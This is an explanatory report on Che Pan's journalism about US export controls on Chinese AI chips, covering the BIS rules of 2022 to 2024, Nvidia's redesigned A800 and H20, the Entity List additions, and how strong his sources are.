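# Che Pan's Reporting on US Export Controls against Chinese AI Chips

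## Che Pan's work and the US rules it follows

Che Pan is a Beijing journalist who covers China's semiconductor and artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Much of his coverage concerns US export controls, which require companies to get the US government's permission to sell certain goods and technology abroad. Since October 2022 these rules have restricted China's supply of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The rules also restrict the machines that make such chips. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the dominant designer. The US government wants to slow China's progress in advanced computing, partly because the technology has military uses. Chinese officials call the controls an abuse of the idea of national security.

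Che Pan took a master's degree in financial regulation and risk management at Sciences Po in Paris, covered China's economy at Caixin, a Chinese financial news group, and joined the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, in 2020. Che Pan began writing about chips before the main US rules began. An early story described how Chinese companies had put the most advanced chips on hold and turned to older, "mature" manufacturing technology. By April 2025 Che Pan was writing from Beijing for the news agency Reuters. *Huawei readies new AI chip for mass shipment*, a Reuters story by Fanny Potkin and Che Pan, reported on a Chinese rival to Nvidia's products.

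Between mid-October 2024 and the end of January 2025, SCMP ran more than 40 stories under Che Pan's name, alone or with colleagues. Some covered Washington's plans for new rules, and others covered subjects such as a luxury sports car from the phone maker Xiaomi or a new president at a Shanghai chipmaker. In these news reports, Che Pan describes a measure and collects reactions to it, but recommends no policy to either government. Strong language in the stories often comes from someone else. For example, SCMP headlined an October 2022 story with the words "under siege", which echo an analyst whom Che Pan quoted in it.

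A few pieces are more interpretive. In a 2023 feature built around a Chinese television drama about chipmaking, Che Pan wrote that Beijing had moved from "the usual chest-thumping" to calculated retaliation. The piece closest to a personal analysis is "China's chip sector navigates obstacle course", a 30 December 2024 briefing for SCMP Plus, the newspaper's premium service. In it, Che Pan argued that nobody can date the start of the technology war between the US and China exactly, but that everyone places it in Donald Trump's first administration, with semiconductors at the forefront. Relations have warmed and cooled since then, but the rivalry has generally intensified.

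The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of the US Congress, supports that chronology and also dates the tightening from 2018. According to the report, the first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip group, and the Biden administration then added controls on whole classes of technology. In a year-end review of the industry, Che Pan wrote that US sanctions had exposed weak links in China's supply chain and had also motivated new efforts at self-sufficiency. The first claim is easy to document, but the second is more contestable because China had announced in 2014, years before the controls, that it meant to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030.

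Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, has owned SCMP since 2016, and it buys AI chips. SCMP disclosed the connection in an October 2023 story that named its owner among the technology companies that had rushed to order the chips Nvidia made for China. Reuters reporting carried in Inquirer Business' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* also named Alibaba and Tencent as buyers, and Reuters' *Chinese tech giants pursue Nvidia AI chips despite Beijing's warning* (2025) found Alibaba still keen on them. A US rule that cuts off Nvidia's sales therefore directly hurts the newspaper's owner. This is a reason to look for outside confirmation when SCMP reports on how Chinese technology companies are coping, though it is not evidence that Alibaba shaped a story.

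### What the sources can establish

SCMP ran many of these stories under the standing headline "Tech war", and they tend to follow one pattern. A September 2022 *Tech war* story by Che Pan and Tracy Qu opened with the news that US officials had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their strongest AI chips to China. It then cited Chinese analysts and industry insiders, who predicted trouble for data centres and facial recognition, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, who condemned the move. At Reuters three years later, Brenda Goh and Che Pan (2025) used a similar mix of sources in *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*: a Huawei executive's speech, several analysts, an unnamed person in chip distribution and a foreign ministry reply.

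The text of a US rule establishes what companies must do, but not how strictly officials will review license applications. In September 2022, the Commerce Department had not published a rule or announced anything, and the story relied on Reuters' reporting of what Nvidia and AMD had disclosed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that this partial disclosure had caused confusion until the full policy appeared in October.

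Official Chinese replies are good evidence only of Beijing's position. Wang called the September measure "technology hegemonism". In October another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, reacted to a far broader set of rules by saying the US wanted to "maintain technological hegemony". The two replies were so similar that a reader could not have learned from them which measure hurt more or how Beijing intended to respond.

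Over the years, Che Pan has gone back to some of the analysts who can explain a rule and estimate its reach, including Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research. In a *Tech war* story of October 2022, Liu told Che Pan that "a siege is forming". In October 2024, after a research firm had found Taiwanese-made parts in a Huawei AI processor, Liu told Che Pan that US sanctions had "proven to be porous". The remarks are compatible, since the first concerned what the rules aimed at and the second how they had worked, but the first was a forecast that readers in 2022 could not test.

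Company filings are more reliable, at least on facts. When the US put a group of Chinese organisations on a watch list in October 2022, Che Pan and Iris Deng reported in a *Tech war* story that month that most had made no public comment, but the equipment maker Naura had told the Shenzhen stock exchange that one of its subsidiaries was on the list. A listed company is accountable to its exchange for such a statement, but it has more freedom, and a motive to reassure investors, when it estimates how much harm a sanction will do. Admissions of harm deserve more weight because they go against that motive. Che Pan reported one in November 2024 from Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips others design). Zhao said that US restrictions kept SMIC from taking full advantage of the demand for AI chips. SMIC had posted record revenue the day before.

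Executives' public speeches provide less information than laboratory work. Che Pan noted that industry leaders at the Semicon China trade fair in Shanghai called for global cooperation, and none of them mentioned the growing US controls. He often cites TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes devices apart, whose engineers showed that a Huawei phone from late 2024 contained South Korean memory chips. A teardown can identify a part but not how or when Huawei obtained it.

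The most newsworthy claims come from unnamed sources, and these are the hardest for readers to check. In November 2023 a sales manager at a large Beijing distributor of Nvidia products told Che Pan that Nvidia had developed three replacements for chips that Washington had just barred. The story relied on the manager and an earlier report by the Chinese news site CLS.cn, and it included no comment from Nvidia. The claim proved right, as the Congressional Research Service lists the same three models. A distributor is well placed to know which products a supplier is offering, but the manager would have been a weak source on whether Washington would allow the replacements. In reporting on the black market for barred GPUs, Che Pan and Deng quoted a Shanghai engineer whom they identified only by the surname Tang. Such an account can show that the trade exists but is weak evidence of its size.

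"People familiar with the matter" are even harder to weigh, because they could be officials, employees, customers or lobbyists, who know different things and have different reasons to talk. Che Pan usually says how many there were. A November 2024 report on a foundry's notice to its Chinese customers cited one, and a related report two months later cited three. Three sources are better than one if they learned the fact separately, but readers can seldom tell whether they did.

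### Licences and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its main tool is the licence, which permits a seller to supply a given item to a given customer. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to the most sensitive cases, which means officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Che Pan reported in October 2022 that BIS would apply this presumption to equipment for Chinese-owned chip plants and judge supplies to foreign-owned plants in China case by case. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *New Bargaining Chips* (2022), the difference depended on where the plant's owner has its headquarters. BIS confirmed in October 2023 that the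 presumption still allows approval in individual cases.

Headlines, including SCMP's, tend to call these rules a "ban". Nvidia objected to the word in 2022. In Yicai Global's *US' New Rules Are Not a Complete Ban on AI Chip Sales*, the company said it needed additional permission and could apply for it, but conceded that "we may not be able to get it". The distinction may have mattered little to a chip buyer in Beijing at the time, but it has mattered a great deal in other cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the US trade blacklist throughout that period, and BIS added SMIC in December 2020.

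That blacklist is the Entity List, which BIS uses for foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who supplies them with items under US control needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. During Che Pan's SCMP coverage, a listing applied only to the companies and subsidiaries it named, so businesses could avoid the restrictions by restructuring. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese state-backed group in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology.

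The Unverified List is milder. It holds organisations whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check. Che Pan and Deng wrote that those on it are "ineligible to receive" items under US export rules, which overstates the effect. Exporters can still sell to these organisations, but they cannot use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from the customer before shipping controlled goods that need no licence. The greater danger is a later move to the Entity List, which the story described accurately. Under a policy of 7 October 2022, BIS can move an organisation there if it fails to supply the information BIS wants. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) that BIS can also do so if the host government keeps blocking inspections. Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory, was on the Unverified List when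 Che Pan and Deng wrote, and BIS moved it to the Entity List that December.

### Goods from outside the United States

Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so US licences and lists would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from America. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, if the destination or customer also meets a further condition. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020, when it required foreign companies to get a US licence before making chips for Huawei with American tools. In October 2022 BIS widened the rule to cover advanced computing chips bound for China and supercomputers there. Gibson Dunn's *New Export Controls on China* records that BIS also added a footnote to the entries of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. For these organisations, the rule covers even foreign-made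 goods well below the most advanced. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) called the October 2022 controls the most restrictive against Chinese organisations since the Huawei rule.

A seller's liability depends largely on what it knows, so a seller deceived by a buyer may have broken no rule. Because a foreign manufacturer may not know where its product will end up, BIS published a model certificate that companies in a supply chain can use to assure one another about the goods. Clifford Chance noted that the certificate is optional and does not excuse a company from investigating its customers.

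### One chip from design to buyer

Nvidia's A800 passed through most of these controls. It was a tailored chip, meaning one that a US company redesigns for China to stay within the limits in force at the time. It replaced the A100, which the October 2022 rules had restricted.

Nvidia designs its chips in California and sends the designs to a foundry in Taiwan. US export rules apply to this transfer because the designs are US technology, but the new licence requirement applied to China, not Taiwan. Li Panpan, of the Chinese chip-news site Ijiwei, reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) would make and package the A800 and that another Taiwanese company, King Yuan Electronics, would test it.

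The foreign direct product rule applies when the finished chip leaves Taiwan. Even if an A100 has never been in the United States, shipping it to China requires a US licence because it has a US design and is made in factories that use a lot of US equipment. The A800 could be shipped without one because Nvidia had slowed the connection between chips enough to stay within the limit. The rule also covers Chinese designs, so if a Chinese company had designed a chip as powerful as the A100 and ordered it from TSMC, TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver it.

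The restrictions also depended on the buyer. Tencent and Alibaba were on neither BIS list and could order A800s freely. The 28 footnoted organisations needed a BIS licence, however slow the chip. A shipment under US jurisdiction to a buyer on the Unverified List would have required extra paperwork but would not have been refused automatically. US rules also cover the resale of controlled chips inside China, but BIS can enforce them only if it learns of the resale, and it has had trouble inspecting even licensed users there.

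### The four rounds

- **7 October 2022:** BIS required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and widened the foreign direct product rule.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS extended the controls to chips that US companies had tailored for China.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS restricted advanced memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
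- **15 January 2025:** BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, which the second Trump administration rescinded that May.

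## The October 2022 and October 2023 rules

### The order to Nvidia and AMD

The controls on AI chips began in August 2022, when US officials privately told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 and H100 to customers in China and told its smaller rival AMD that the MI250 now needed a licence. Che Pan and Tracy Qu called this an escalation, because earlier sanctions had targeted particular companies or chipmaking machines, while this one covered every Chinese buyer of the chips. Their sources expected companies without stockpiles to struggle to find alternatives and settle for less efficient chips. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin complained of "technology hegemonism" and accused the US of using its technological lead to hold back developing countries.

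The cut-off was gradual. SCMP reported from an AI conference in Shanghai that Nvidia could keep exporting A100s until March 2023 for US clients with business in China. It could also fill orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. Industry insiders told SCMP they expected Chinese companies to stockpile chips, and the carmaker Xpeng said it already had years of reserves.

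Delegates at the Shanghai conference disagreed about whether Chinese chip designers would gain. One, from a Chinese GPU company, thought local firms could benefit and suggested packing more local chips together to make up for the chips' weakness, but conceded that local suppliers had little chance with clients who already used Nvidia. An employee of a server company in Tianjin said that A100 servers were used mainly for government work, such as identifying criminals and monitoring traffic, and would be very hard to replace. These two admissions are more convincing than a claim in the state-run Global Times that local chips could do most of what Nvidia's did, because it was unclear which Nvidia chips the speaker meant.

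### The rule of 7 October 2022

Five weeks later BIS published a rule much broader than the order, and it took effect in stages. According to BIS's summary, the equipment controls began on 7 October and the limits on American staff on 12 October. The controls on AI chips followed on 21 October.

Che Pan's story about the rule concentrated on Chinese factories. It gave three limits, which determine whether a plant counts as advanced:

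- **Logic chips**, which do the computing: 16 or 14 nanometres, or below. A smaller number means a more advanced manufacturing process.
- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory: 18 nanometres or less, measured as half the distance between repeated features on the chip.
- **NAND flash**, which stores data when the power is off: 128 or more layers of memory cells.

Suppliers needed a licence to send US-controlled items to a Chinese plant making chips at these levels. When it widened the foreign direct product rule, BIS also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List. Taiwanese analyst Arisa Liu, who saw "a siege" forming, told Che Pan that Washington was targeting supercomputing, AI and chip manufacturing together. Shares in the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the equipment maker Naura fell when markets reopened.

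In September 2024 Che Pan reported that TechInsights had found a Yangtze Memory flash chip with 160 active layers, and in January 2025 that ChangXin Memory, China's leading DRAM maker, had reached 16 nanometres. Both companies had passed the 2022 limits, so the limits did not cap what Chinese plants could make. This does not prove that the rule failed, because it restricted the supply of equipment, and plants could keep using machines they had bought earlier.

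The rule barred "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. In *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, Che Pan's colleague Ann Cao reviewed the published profiles of executives at listed Chinese chip companies and found dozens with US citizenship. Many had worked in the American industry before returning to China. Ruan Donghui, a lawyer at Dentons, said the rule could cast a shadow over such staff, although its application was still unclear.

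Iris Deng reported that the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, called the rule "arbitrary" and asked Washington to return to trade talks for the sake of "millions of semiconductor workers and professionals". The association issued its statement in both Chinese and English, presumably to reach foreign readers too.

Local officials were more practical. In November 2022 the high-tech district of Wuxi, a chipmaking city near Shanghai, called in Hua Hong and foreign manufacturers such as Germany's Infineon. According to SCMP, this was the first time Chinese officials had acknowledged helping companies cope with the rule. The companies described delayed and cancelled shipments of equipment and materials. They asked for easier imports of second-hand machines and for permission to refurbish equipment in free trade zones, and the district agreed to pass the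 requests to higher authorities. Such specific complaints and requests are good evidence of early damage.

In December BIS put another 36 organisations on the Entity List. Ann Cao reported that they included China's most advanced AI chip companies.

### How the A800 stayed within the limits

The October 2022 rule required a licence for a chip only if it reached two limits at once. The first was a speed of data exchange with other chips, which the law firm Covington (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes a second. The second was a computing power score of 4,800. BIS calculated this score, which it later named "total processing performance", by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* converts the 4,800 limit to 300 trillion operations a second for the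 16-bit numbers common in AI training.

The A100 performs 312 trillion such operations a second, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. It therefore reached both limits and needed a licence.

Nvidia gave the A800 the same computing power as the A100 but cut its data-transfer speed to 400 gigabytes a second. Because the chip reached only one of the limits, Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Fortune (2023) describes the same change in the H800, the Chinese version of the more powerful H100. The slower connection matters most when a company trains a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips, because the chips must keep exchanging results.

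Che Pan reported on the A800 in November 2022, after Reuters revealed it. An Nvidia spokesman said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes a second. A Beijing distributor was already promoting the A800 to Chinese clients, and Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter.

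September's forecast that buyers would struggle to find alternatives was out of date within about two months. Che Pan's A800 story still said that the US ban had dealt "a heavy blow" to China's ability to develop advanced AI models. That was a fair description of the original order, but it fits poorly with the story's own news that Nvidia had a close substitute on sale. Nvidia had good reason to be quick, because China provided about 25% of its sales and the company had estimated that the restrictions would cost it about $400 million in one quarter.

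### The 2023 rule and the H20

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-transfer limit and made a total processing performance of 4,800 enough to require a licence. The A800, at 4,992, was over this threshold, and the H800 was at more than three times the threshold.

A limit on total power alone would have left another way out, because a designer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones and sell them together. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. The denser a chip, the lower the total at which the controls began:

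- At a total of 1,600 or more, a chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence.
- Between 2,400 and 4,800, a density of 1.6 was enough to bring a chip under the controls.
- Between 1,600 and 2,400, the figure was 3.2.

For chips in the second and third groups with a density below 5.92, a seller could in some cases notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence. The A800 also exceeded the density limit. Its area is about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

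Nvidia next responded with the H20, a cut-down H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of 148 × 16 = 2,368. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the total is the same. That is 32 below 2,400, the total at which a density of 1.6 would have brought the chip under the controls. Dividing the total by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for chips in its range.

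| Chip | Data transfer (gigabytes a second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Outside the limits | Licence needed |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | about 19 | Outside the limits | Licence needed |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Would have been outside | Outside the limits |

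The H20's data-transfer speed is more than twice the A800's. Nvidia no longer had to slow the connection once BIS had stopped measuring it.

Neither test measured memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of fast stacked memory that supplies data at 4 terabytes a second, which helps greatly when a company runs a finished model. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running large language models. The H20 was far weaker for training, with about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power. The 2023 rule therefore limited Chinese buyers who wanted to train models more than those who wanted to run them.

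In November 2023, a sales manager told Che Pan about the H20 and its two smaller companions, the L20 and L2. The manager had been briefed on them only that week. Pan's story also repeated a claim by CLS.cn that all three chips came from the H100. That was right for the H20, but the L20 and L2 use a different Nvidia design.

The research firm Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) had summed up the rule's message to designers of high-performance chips for China as "don't even bother", because the rules would catch up. Nvidia evidently thought the Chinese market was worth another attempt. The rules did catch up with the H20 in 2025, when Washington required a licence for it, but by then Nvidia had been selling it for more than a year.

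### Reactions to the 2023 rule

For a few weeks, though, Chinese sellers did not know whether a replacement would come. The day after the announcement, an Nvidia distributor in Beijing told SCMP that without one "we will be left with nothing to sell". Hours before BIS published the details, Chinese GPU vendors had urged buyers to order A800s and H800s as fast as possible, in a notice that SCMP saw and two vendors confirmed. Shares in Inspur, a large server maker, fell by the daily limit of 10 per cent.

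Iris Deng reported in *Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Nvidia's AI chips* that Inspur was "actively stocking up" and that another company was pressing several Nvidia distributors for supplies. Buyers had less time than they had expected because the US government told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement at once, although the rule was due to take effect in mid-November. Li Dan (2023) reported in *US Asks Nvidia to Immediately Stop Export AI Chip to China* that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were still waiting for H800s they had ordered.

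An employee of the server maker H3C told SCMP that few Chinese companies could match American AI processors in hardware or software. Brady Wang, of the research firm Counterpoint, pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers, although Beijing's data rules made this harder. China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rule and asked Washington to lift its chip restrictions. The Chinese embassy in the US called the measures arbitrary and political in a statement reported by the trade publication DIGITIMES.

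### Biren and Moore Threads

On the same day, BIS put two of Nvidia's would-be Chinese competitors on the Entity List, the GPU designers Biren Technology and Moore Threads. Biren was founded in Shanghai in 2019, and a former head of Nvidia's China business set up Moore Threads in Beijing in 2020. The 13 organisations BIS named included seven with "Biren" in their names and three with "Moore Thread".

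BIS (2023) objected to the two companies' development of advanced computing chips, which it said can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It did not accuse either company of supplying a weapons programme. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for any item subject to US export regulations. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to the 13 listed entities, which threatened their access to foundries abroad.

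Both companies objected. Biren said it would appeal to the US authorities and called on them to "re-examine" the decision, according to an SCMP report reprinted in The Korea Times as *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow* (2023). Moore Threads said it had strictly followed the law wherever it operated. That did not address BIS's case, which was based on the nature of the chips rather than any breach of the law.

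Zhang Xiaorong, of the Chinese research institute Shendu Technology, predicted that the two companies would see demand plunge and technical progress slow. The prediction of slower progress had a firm basis, because neither company owns a factory and TSMC had reportedly suspended work for Biren in 2022.

Che Pan's later reporting contains less evidence of the fall in demand. In September 2024 Che Pan wrote that Biren had hired a broker to prepare it for a stock market listing, and two months later that Moore Threads had done the same. Biren also said that autumn that its hardware had become much better at training large language models. A company preparing to list expects to find investors, but it may still lack a foundry or enough customers. Still, neither firm was acting as if it was about to close, and with Nvidia's best chips barred, each had a larger home market to compete for.

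### Local chips and official advice in 2024

Huawei benefited sooner. In 2024 Che Pan reported that its Ascend 910B processor had spread through Chinese industry in "AI boxes", machines sold with the chips, a trained AI model and industry-specific software already installed. Buyers don't have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips, which is one of the main costs of changing supplier. Industry insiders told Che Pan that Huawei had become a key supplier, but its further rise depended on how quickly it could increase production. Two sources said that by late September Huawei was sending samples of an improved processor, the 910C, to large server companies.

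On 7 October 2024 Che Pan, citing two sources, reported that Chinese authorities had informally advised companies to choose local AI chips over Nvidia's, but stressed that there was no official ban on the H20. Bloomberg had already reported similar advice, and Fortune's *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (2024) had described the effect on share prices a week earlier. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Recommend Domestic AI Chips Over Nvidia to Local Companies*, Che Pan's story added another source's statement that Chinese companies could still order H20s freely in August. The Decoder reported that some companies ignored the advice and stocked up on Nvidia chips before the next US sanctions, while also buying some from Huawei to satisfy officials.

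A week later, on 14 October, Che Pan reported seemingly opposite advice from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank. CAICT told data centres to choose Nvidia's A100 and H100 "if the conditions allow". Those with more modest needs could use the H20 or a Chinese chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese think tank advises data centers to stick with Nvidia AI GPUs*, CAICT's reasons were the high cost and complex engineering of moving AI models to Chinese chips.

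CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, one of the regulators behind the informal advice, but its recommendations differed from the officials' because they were dealing with different problems. The officials wanted to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers. Stating their preference privately let them press companies without announcing a ban or cutting off AI developers that still needed Nvidia. CAICT published technical advice for data-centre operators about which hardware would work best at an affordable price. Nvidia could no longer sell CAICT's first choices to China without a licence, so an operator could follow the recommendation only with existing stock or supplies from elsewhere. A company could reasonably keep its current models on Nvidia hardware, as CAICT suggested, and buy Huawei chips for new projects, as the officials wished.

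The government later moved from advice to orders. In September 2025, regulators barred the largest Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). By July 2026, Nvidia was expected to lose market share to local firms as the H20 became harder to find, according to a survey covered by Fortune (2026).

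## The December 2024 rules and Entity List additions

### Two stories before the rule

In November 2024, the Chinese chip industry expected President Joe Biden to tighten export controls once more before leaving office. On 26 November, Che Pan reported that Washington was preparing to restrict South Korean exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that advanced AI chips need. Industry insiders said losing this supply would put China in a difficult position because it lacked domestic alternatives. According to the story, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung each had about 48 per cent of the world HBM market in 2023.

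Two days later, citing two people familiar with the matter, Che Pan reported that the US would put roughly 200 Chinese companies on the Entity List. They would include several major suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, along with factories and manufacturing partners of Huawei.

BIS published the rule on 2 December. Both stories had identified its main targets, but BIS added 140 organisations, fewer than the reported 200. *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024), a Bloomberg story published at almost the same time as Che Pan's second, came closer with "more than 100". Hawkins's sources warned that the plan had changed several times, so Che Pan's sources may have known an earlier version.

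A warning in late November came too late to be useful to memory buyers. Reuters had reported the likely memory controls in late July, and Chinese companies were stockpiling heavily by early August, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

### The rule and the 140 listings

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the memory and equipment controls, which left buyers four more weeks to stock up.

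Che Pan described all 140 additions to the Entity List as Chinese, while CSIS called them Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean. CSIS's description matches the locations in the official notice, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which has 136 entries under China, two under South Korea and one each under Japan and Singapore. The four outside China are ACM Research Korea, Empyrean Korea, Kingsemi Japan and Skyverse's Singapore company. Kurtenbach (2024), in *U.S. adds 140 firms to list of Chinese technology companies*, described the additions outside China as Chinese-owned businesses, so Che Pan's description fits their ownership.

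The 140 entries cover far fewer separate businesses, because BIS listed many subsidiaries. For example, nine entries include the name of the equipment maker Naura.

BIS said 110 of the entries were for organisations that helped to develop or produce chips for military use. It listed another ten because they might help Huawei make advanced chips in China. It said three more, the electronics company Wingtech and two investment firms, had helped the Chinese government try to acquire foreign companies with sensitive chipmaking technology. BIS also tightened 14 existing entries, several of them for parts of SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips.

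### Why memory, equipment and design software matter

A modern AI chip combines a processor with stacks of HBM in one package. If the memory is slow, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

The rule classifies memory by "memory bandwidth density", the data transfer rate in gigabytes a second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. CSIS gives the threshold for the strictest controls as 3.3. A stack of 100 square millimetres would exceed it if it supplied more than 330 gigabytes a second. Under this threshold, companies could still sell HBM2, introduced in 2016, but no newer generation.

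Covington (2024) says that the rule covers every HBM stack then in production. The two statements are consistent because BIS controlled all the stacks and then created a licence exception for some of the less advanced ones. To qualify for the exception, according to CSIS, the seller must supply the memory directly to the final user, who may not use it for AI or put it in AI chips.

The memory controls hurt Huawei more than Nvidia. They do not apply to memory already permanently attached to a processor, because BIS judges the combined product by its computing power and performance density. Nvidia could therefore keep selling its H20 in China with advanced HBM. Huawei, which had bought HBM mainly from Samsung, could no longer legally buy such memory for its Ascend processors. BIS could enforce the controls against the South Korean suppliers under the foreign direct product rule.

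Equipment matters because a country with the right machines can make its own processors and memory. Some of the newly restricted tools make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the layers of an HBM stack. Others help with multipatterning, which prints a fine pattern in several steps when a lithography machine is not precise enough to print it in one. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses this method to make 7-nanometre AI chips for Huawei.

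BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made tools that contain even one chip produced with American equipment. CSIS thought this could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, but left South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia under the rule.

Engineers use design software to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip before a factory makes it. Che Pan described the three restricted software categories as essential for developing semiconductors, which could suggest programs of this kind. BIS's examples are factory programs, such as software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips. Design software falls under a separate provision, which applies if the seller knows that the customer will use it for advanced chips to be made in China. BIS also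 confirmed that its software controls cover the keys that unlock a program or renew access to it, so a Chinese designer who already has an American program may still depend on a US export licence to keep using it.

### Why insiders thought this round was broader

On 3 December, Che Pan reported that industry insiders thought the new sanctions, the third escalation in three years, hit more of the semiconductor supply chain than earlier ones. The Entity List notice supports this view. BIS's October 2023 listings had centred on the GPU designers Biren and Moore Threads, whereas the new notice named toolmakers, gas and materials suppliers, testing companies, a design-software developer, chip factories and investment firms. Caixin (2024) also reported that the measures affected the whole Chinese chip industry.

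BIS named so many companies partly because the 2022 limits on supplies to advanced plants depended on what the seller knew. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters. Listing a company removes most of the doubt about it as a customer. It also helps Japanese and Dutch officials, who have fewer staff to investigate customers.

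One analyst told Coco Feng, Che Pan's SCMP colleague, that only 35 per cent of the chipmaking equipment in use in China was locally made. That left Chinese factories heavily dependent on foreign suppliers. But they had spent two years stockpiling machines, and CSIS expected these stocks to weaken the rule considerably. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* noted that markets had welcomed media reports of a light set of rules, but argued that a close reading showed powerful measures centred on Huawei and SMIC.

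### Why the US spared CXMT

The list did not include ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), an important maker of DRAM, which manufacturers stack to make HBM. On 6 December Che Pan, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US had spared CXMT because Japan objected.

The official notice confirms that CXMT was absent, as Hawkins had reported it would be before the rule. The reason is much less certain. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls 'Under Pressure From Japan'*, which summarises Che Pan's story, says that Japan's influence was only part of the explanation. It also says that Tokyo Electron, Japan's leading toolmaker, was a major supplier to CXMT and had earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of its financial year. This gave Japan a clear motive to object, but it is not evidence that the objection decided the matter in Washington.

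Three days after Che Pan's story, DIGITIMES also reported that Japan had played a crucial role, citing sources in China's supply chain. This is weak confirmation, because the two outlets may have spoken to the same people. Sources in the supply chain would also be more likely to know what CXMT was buying than what American and Japanese officials had said to each other.

CSIS treated the DIGITIMES report as unconfirmed and gave more weight to commercial interests. CXMT's output had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and its equipment suppliers did not want to lose such a customer. Hawkins described months of lobbying by the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which argued that sanctions without allied support would shift their sales to foreign rivals.

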